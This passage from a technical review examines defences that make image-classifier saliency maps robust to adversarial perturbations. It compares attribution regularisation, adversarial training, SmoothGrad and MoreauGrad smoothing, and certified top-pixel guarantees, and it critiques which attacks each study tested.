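IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adversarial training alone produced about four-fifths of the gain in overlap on Flower but only about a fifth on Fashion-MNIST, so the penalty on attributions can account for much of it.

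A network with more robust labels than another can have less robust maps. On Flower, the IG-NORM network classified 24.3% of images correctly under a label attack, compared with 41.9% for the adversarially trained network. But it kept 64.7% of its top pixels under the map attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 55.9%.

The penalty may work better than these figures show, because training didn't minimise it well. On MNIST the ordinary loss typically ended at about 1, while the penalty stayed between 10 and 20. The researchers suspected that the cause was the network designs or the second derivatives the method needs, which can be numerically unstable in deep networks.

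*FAR* (2020) treats these methods as special cases of one objective, which penalises the largest change in the map that a permitted perturbation can cause. Setting the penalty's weight to zero leaves adversarial training, and a particular choice of map and distance gives IG-NORM. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) instead penalises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed maps. Its method can reuse the perturbed images from adversarial training to save computation. But PGD generates those images to raise the loss, so training may not include the perturbations that change the map most.

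### Sparser maps and the question of stability

Adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse gradient maps, with most of the importance on a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation for two-layer ReLU networks. An L∞ attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can change a linear score by up to $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of its gradient. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an L2 norm of about 1, but the attacker can change the first score by $\varepsilon$ and the second by about $1.41\varepsilon$. Training against this attacker therefore favours the sparse gradient.

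Their theorem concerns a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, this one has the smallest sum of the average L1 norm of the gradient and a measure of the function's complexity.

However, a small gradient can still change sharply with the input. Shrinking the gradient without reducing the second derivatives could even make a normalised map easier to disturb, because the map's fragility depends on the ratio between them. The complexity term may limit this effect, but the theorem doesn't bound how much a map can change under attack.

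In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi reported that adversarial training makes maps sparser but, by one measure, less stable. As a remedy, they tried blurring the grids of values inside the network to remove fine fluctuations that would make the gradient change abruptly. After the first block of layers, they applied a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter to each grid, mixed the blurred grids with learned weights and added the result to the originals.

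They used the Gini index for sparsity, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. For stability they used relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and takes the largest value over nearby images with the same label. A lower ROS is better. These are the results for the simple gradient:

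| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
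| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training raised ROS by 5% to 19%. Blurring undid most of that increase on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. The differences for integrated gradients are harder to trust because the paper gives two values, 4.36 and 4.16, for the same blurred CIFAR-10 network. These differ by almost as much as the 0.23 increase that the paper attributes to adversarial training.

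ROS can rise even when the map changes less, if the change in class scores shrinks by a larger factor. For example, if a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its class scores by 0.2, ROS is 2. If the same perturbation changes the map by 20% and the scores by 0.05 after adversarial training, ROS rises to 4.

Sparse maps are at a further disadvantage, because ROS divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.2 to 0.4, and a sparse map has many scores near zero. In Bhusal and colleagues' other test, which added random noise that left the label unchanged, adversarial training instead made the maps more similar to the originals, and blurring increased the similarity further.

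Training on perturbed images lowered accuracy substantially. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where perturbations reached 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 grey levels, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. On ImageNette, perturbations were limited to a single grey level, yet accuracy fell by 25.5 points, or 29.7 with blurring. Accuracy under a label attack reached only 12.2% without blurring and 13.5% with it. Each PGD step on ImageNette was twice the perturbation limit, so a single step could move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, making fine adjustments impossible.

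In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the blurred network easiest to understand, compared with 27% for adversarial training alone and 15% for ordinary training. The study included no direct attacks on the maps, so a map that users find more convincing may still be easy to manipulate.

### Penalising map changes during adversarial training

The other method from March 2026 includes the map in the training objective. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use PGD to find a perturbed image $x'$ that raises the classification loss, then penalise

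$$\text{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x')\bigr) + 0.2\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert_2$$

The first term measures how far the class probabilities $f$ have moved, and the second measures how far the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$ has moved. Another part of the objective pushes the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, which substitutes for human markings of the important regions. The last part trains the model on blends of two images from the same class.

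They trained a ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and scenes and four from wildlife cameras. Under a 10-step PGD attack on the label with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, the accuracy of ordinary networks ranged from 3.6% to 38.5%. The new method raised accuracy to between 42.4% and 98.2%. Accuracy on clean images rose on five of the eight sets and fell by at most 1.1 points on the others. Training took 16% longer.

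These results concern labels. As evidence that the maps are stable, Chen and colleagues show heat maps of three photographs before and after a PGD attack, in which the highlighted area stays on the dog. They don't report the overlap, correlation or distance between the maps. Removing the greyscale term left accuracy under the label attack the same or higher on six of the eight sets. That version still included the penalty on map changes, so the test doesn't measure the penalty's own effect.

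The greyscale term also makes stability a doubtful sign of success. A faint perturbation hardly changes the greyscale copy, so a network could produce a stable map by imitating its input's brightness, and that map would resist attack without explaining the decision. Using human markings instead of the greyscale copy would weaken this objection, and it also improved accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar kinds of photographs.

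### Averaging the map over nearby images

Retraining isn't the only option. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise $Z$ to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients, which approximates

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[\nabla S_c(x + Z)\bigr], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\mathbf{I})$$

MoreauGrad, which Zhang and Farnia proposed in 2023, takes the gradient of a smoothed score called the Moreau envelope:

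$$S_c^\rho(x) = \min_{u}\Bigl\{S_c(u) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert u - x \rVert_2^2\Bigr\}, \qquad \nabla S_c^\rho(x) = \frac{x - u^*}{\rho}$$

Here $u^*$ is the image that minimises the expression in braces. It is close to $x$ but has a lower class score, and the map shows which pixels have to change to turn $x$ into $u^*$.

The earlier two-pixel example, $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5) + 2\max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$ with $x_2 = 0.8$, shows the effect of both methods. The table gives the first pixel's share of the importance on either side of the jump at $x_1 = 0.5$:

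| Map | $x_1 = 0.49$ | $x_1 = 0.51$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0 | 0.333 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.15$ | 0.195 | 0.212 |
| MoreauGrad, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.048 |

SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad both turn the jump into a gradual slope and limit how far a perturbation of a given size can move the map before normalisation. If the gradient's L2 norm never exceeds $G$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the SmoothGrad map by at most about $0.8\,G\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. For a convex score, it changes the MoreauGrad map by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\rho$. Network scores generally aren't convex, so MoreauGrad needs a limit on how sharply the score can bend downwards. A ReLU unit with a negative output weight breaks that limit at its kink, but smoothing the score with noise first removes the kink.

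The SmoothGrad bound can guarantee stability at the budgets of real attacks only with a great deal of smoothing. Two gradients of length at most $G$ can never differ by more than $2G$, so at Oskouie and Farnia's probable L2 budget of 3.91 for Tiny-ImageNet, the bound adds no information unless $\sigma$ is above about 1.6. That is more than the whole brightness range, and noise that strong would obscure the photograph. However, the bound describes the worst case, and a real averaged map may resist attack much better.

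An attacker can adapt by replacing ReLU with softplus and following the gradient of the averaged map. This takes more computation but is not fundamentally harder. With 50 noisy copies, a 150-step PGD attack has to differentiate 7,500 maps for each image. A universal attack needs a similar amount of computation only once, in advance, so averaging could make universal attacks relatively more attractive.

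### Guarantees for the most important pixels

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation of size up to a radius $r$, whatever attack produces it, can push the overlap below a stated minimum. For example, a certified overlap of 60% with $k = 1000$ means that at least 600 of the original top 1,000 pixels will stay in the top 1,000. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, credit the first such bound to Levine and colleagues (2019), who proved it for a version of SmoothGrad that simplifies each noisy map before averaging.

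Gu and colleagues certify that all of the top $k$ cells in a CAM map remain in the top $k$. Their method, CORGI, calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each cell could take under any L∞ perturbation within the radius. If the lowest possible value among the original top cells is above the highest possible value among the rest, no such perturbation can change the set.

Suppose three cells have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and $k = 2$. If each value can move by at most 0.1, the second cell stays at 0.5 or more and the third at 0.4 or less, so the same two cells stay on top. If each can move by 0.2, the ranges of the second and third cells overlap and the method gives no guarantee. An attack may still be impossible, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones.

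For one picture of a "no entry" sign, Gu and colleagues certified the top 15 of 576 cells up to a radius of 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a quarter of a grey level, and about a thirty-fifth of the budget of 8 grey levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used. A per-image attack displaced one of the 15 cells at a budget of 0.002 and 12 of them at 0.07. The true limit lies between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack. Over 200 traffic signs from two classes, that attack was typically about five times the certified radius, leaving out nine signs for which it needed an unusually large perturbation.

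The network had only four convolutional layers, but each image still took about a minute. The certified radius for the map was almost always smaller than the radius for the label. The map's certificate doesn't cover the label, so a guarantee for both has to use the smaller of the two radii.

Anani and colleagues' method works for much larger networks and any type of map. It proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the top $K$% of pixels in a map as important and the rest as unimportant.
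2. Repeat this for 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$.
3. Certify a pixel if, with high statistical confidence, it gets the same mark in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified L2 radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and a shift this small can't turn a 75% majority into a minority. The guarantee applies to the majority mark over the noisy copies, not to the original map.

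A radius of 0.10 is tiny for a whole photograph. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows an average change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value, although an attacker could instead change a single value by about 26 grey levels. Oskouie and Farnia probably used a budget 39 times larger, on smaller images.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 types of map on 100 ImageNet photographs with each of five classifiers. On ResNet-18, they could certify close to 0% of the pixels in the input-level simple gradient and integrated gradients maps. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, had the best results at that level. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score backwards through the network, came second.

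A pixel is certified only if its mark stays the same under noise with a typical L2 length of about 58, almost 600 times the radius of 0.10 that the certificate covers. A score near 0% therefore reflects how the gradient maps react to heavy noise more than how vulnerable they are to a faint, carefully chosen perturbation. It doesn't show that every attack of size 0.10 would change the maps.

A map with many certified pixels isn't necessarily useful. Anani and colleagues certified a large share of the pixels in simple gradient maps when they computed the gradient at the network's last spatial layer instead of at the input. But these maps were almost constant grid patterns, and they located the right object in a composite of four photographs no better than chance.

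### Why these guarantees cover universal perturbations

Both certificates apply to every perturbation within the radius, including universal ones. If image $i$ has a certified radius $r_i$, a universal perturbation $v$ can push its map below the certified overlap only if $r_i < \lVert v \rVert$. For example, if 80 of 100 images have a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, a universal perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can do this to at most 20 of the 100.

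Anani and colleagues' radius of 0.10 is measured in the L2 norm, so it covers a universal perturbation with an L∞ budget only if that perturbation's L2 norm is at most 0.10.

Resistance to universal attacks does not guarantee resistance to per-image ones. In the earlier linear model, a defence could defeat universal attacks by making the fragile directions differ between images, while leaving each image as easy to attack individually as before.

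### Which attacks the defences faced

An attack is adapted to a defence if the attacker knows how the defence works and computes the perturbation against the defended network and map. A defence that hasn't been tested against an adapted attack may seem strong only because it stops attacks designed for a different network or map.

| Study | Per-image attack on the map | Universal attack on the map |
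|---|---|---|
| *Robust Attribution Regularization* | Yes, on each trained network | No |
| Bhusal and colleagues | No; random noise and label attacks | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No; label attacks and three example maps | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes, aimed at the certified cells | Covered by the guarantee |
| Anani and colleagues | Covered by the guarantee | Covered by the guarantee |

None of these studies ran both per-image and universal attacks on the maps. Chen and colleagues refer to robustness "under universal perturbations", but their four attacks compute a new perturbation for each image.

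The attack in *Robust Attribution Regularization* was adapted in a basic way: it followed the defended network's own gradients and targeted the same type of map. Gu and colleagues adapted theirs further by choosing the final image according to the exact overlap that they certify. They found that running more than 300 steps made little difference, which is some evidence that their attack hadn't stopped too soon.

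Testing with a universal attack would be useful even for a defence meant only to stop per-image attacks. Training can flatten the gradients that PGD follows without removing the perturbations that change the map, and the defence would then look better against PGD than it is. If a UPI beat PGD on a defended network, as one did on Oskouie and Farnia's undefended two-layer CNN, that would show that PGD alone was too weak a test.
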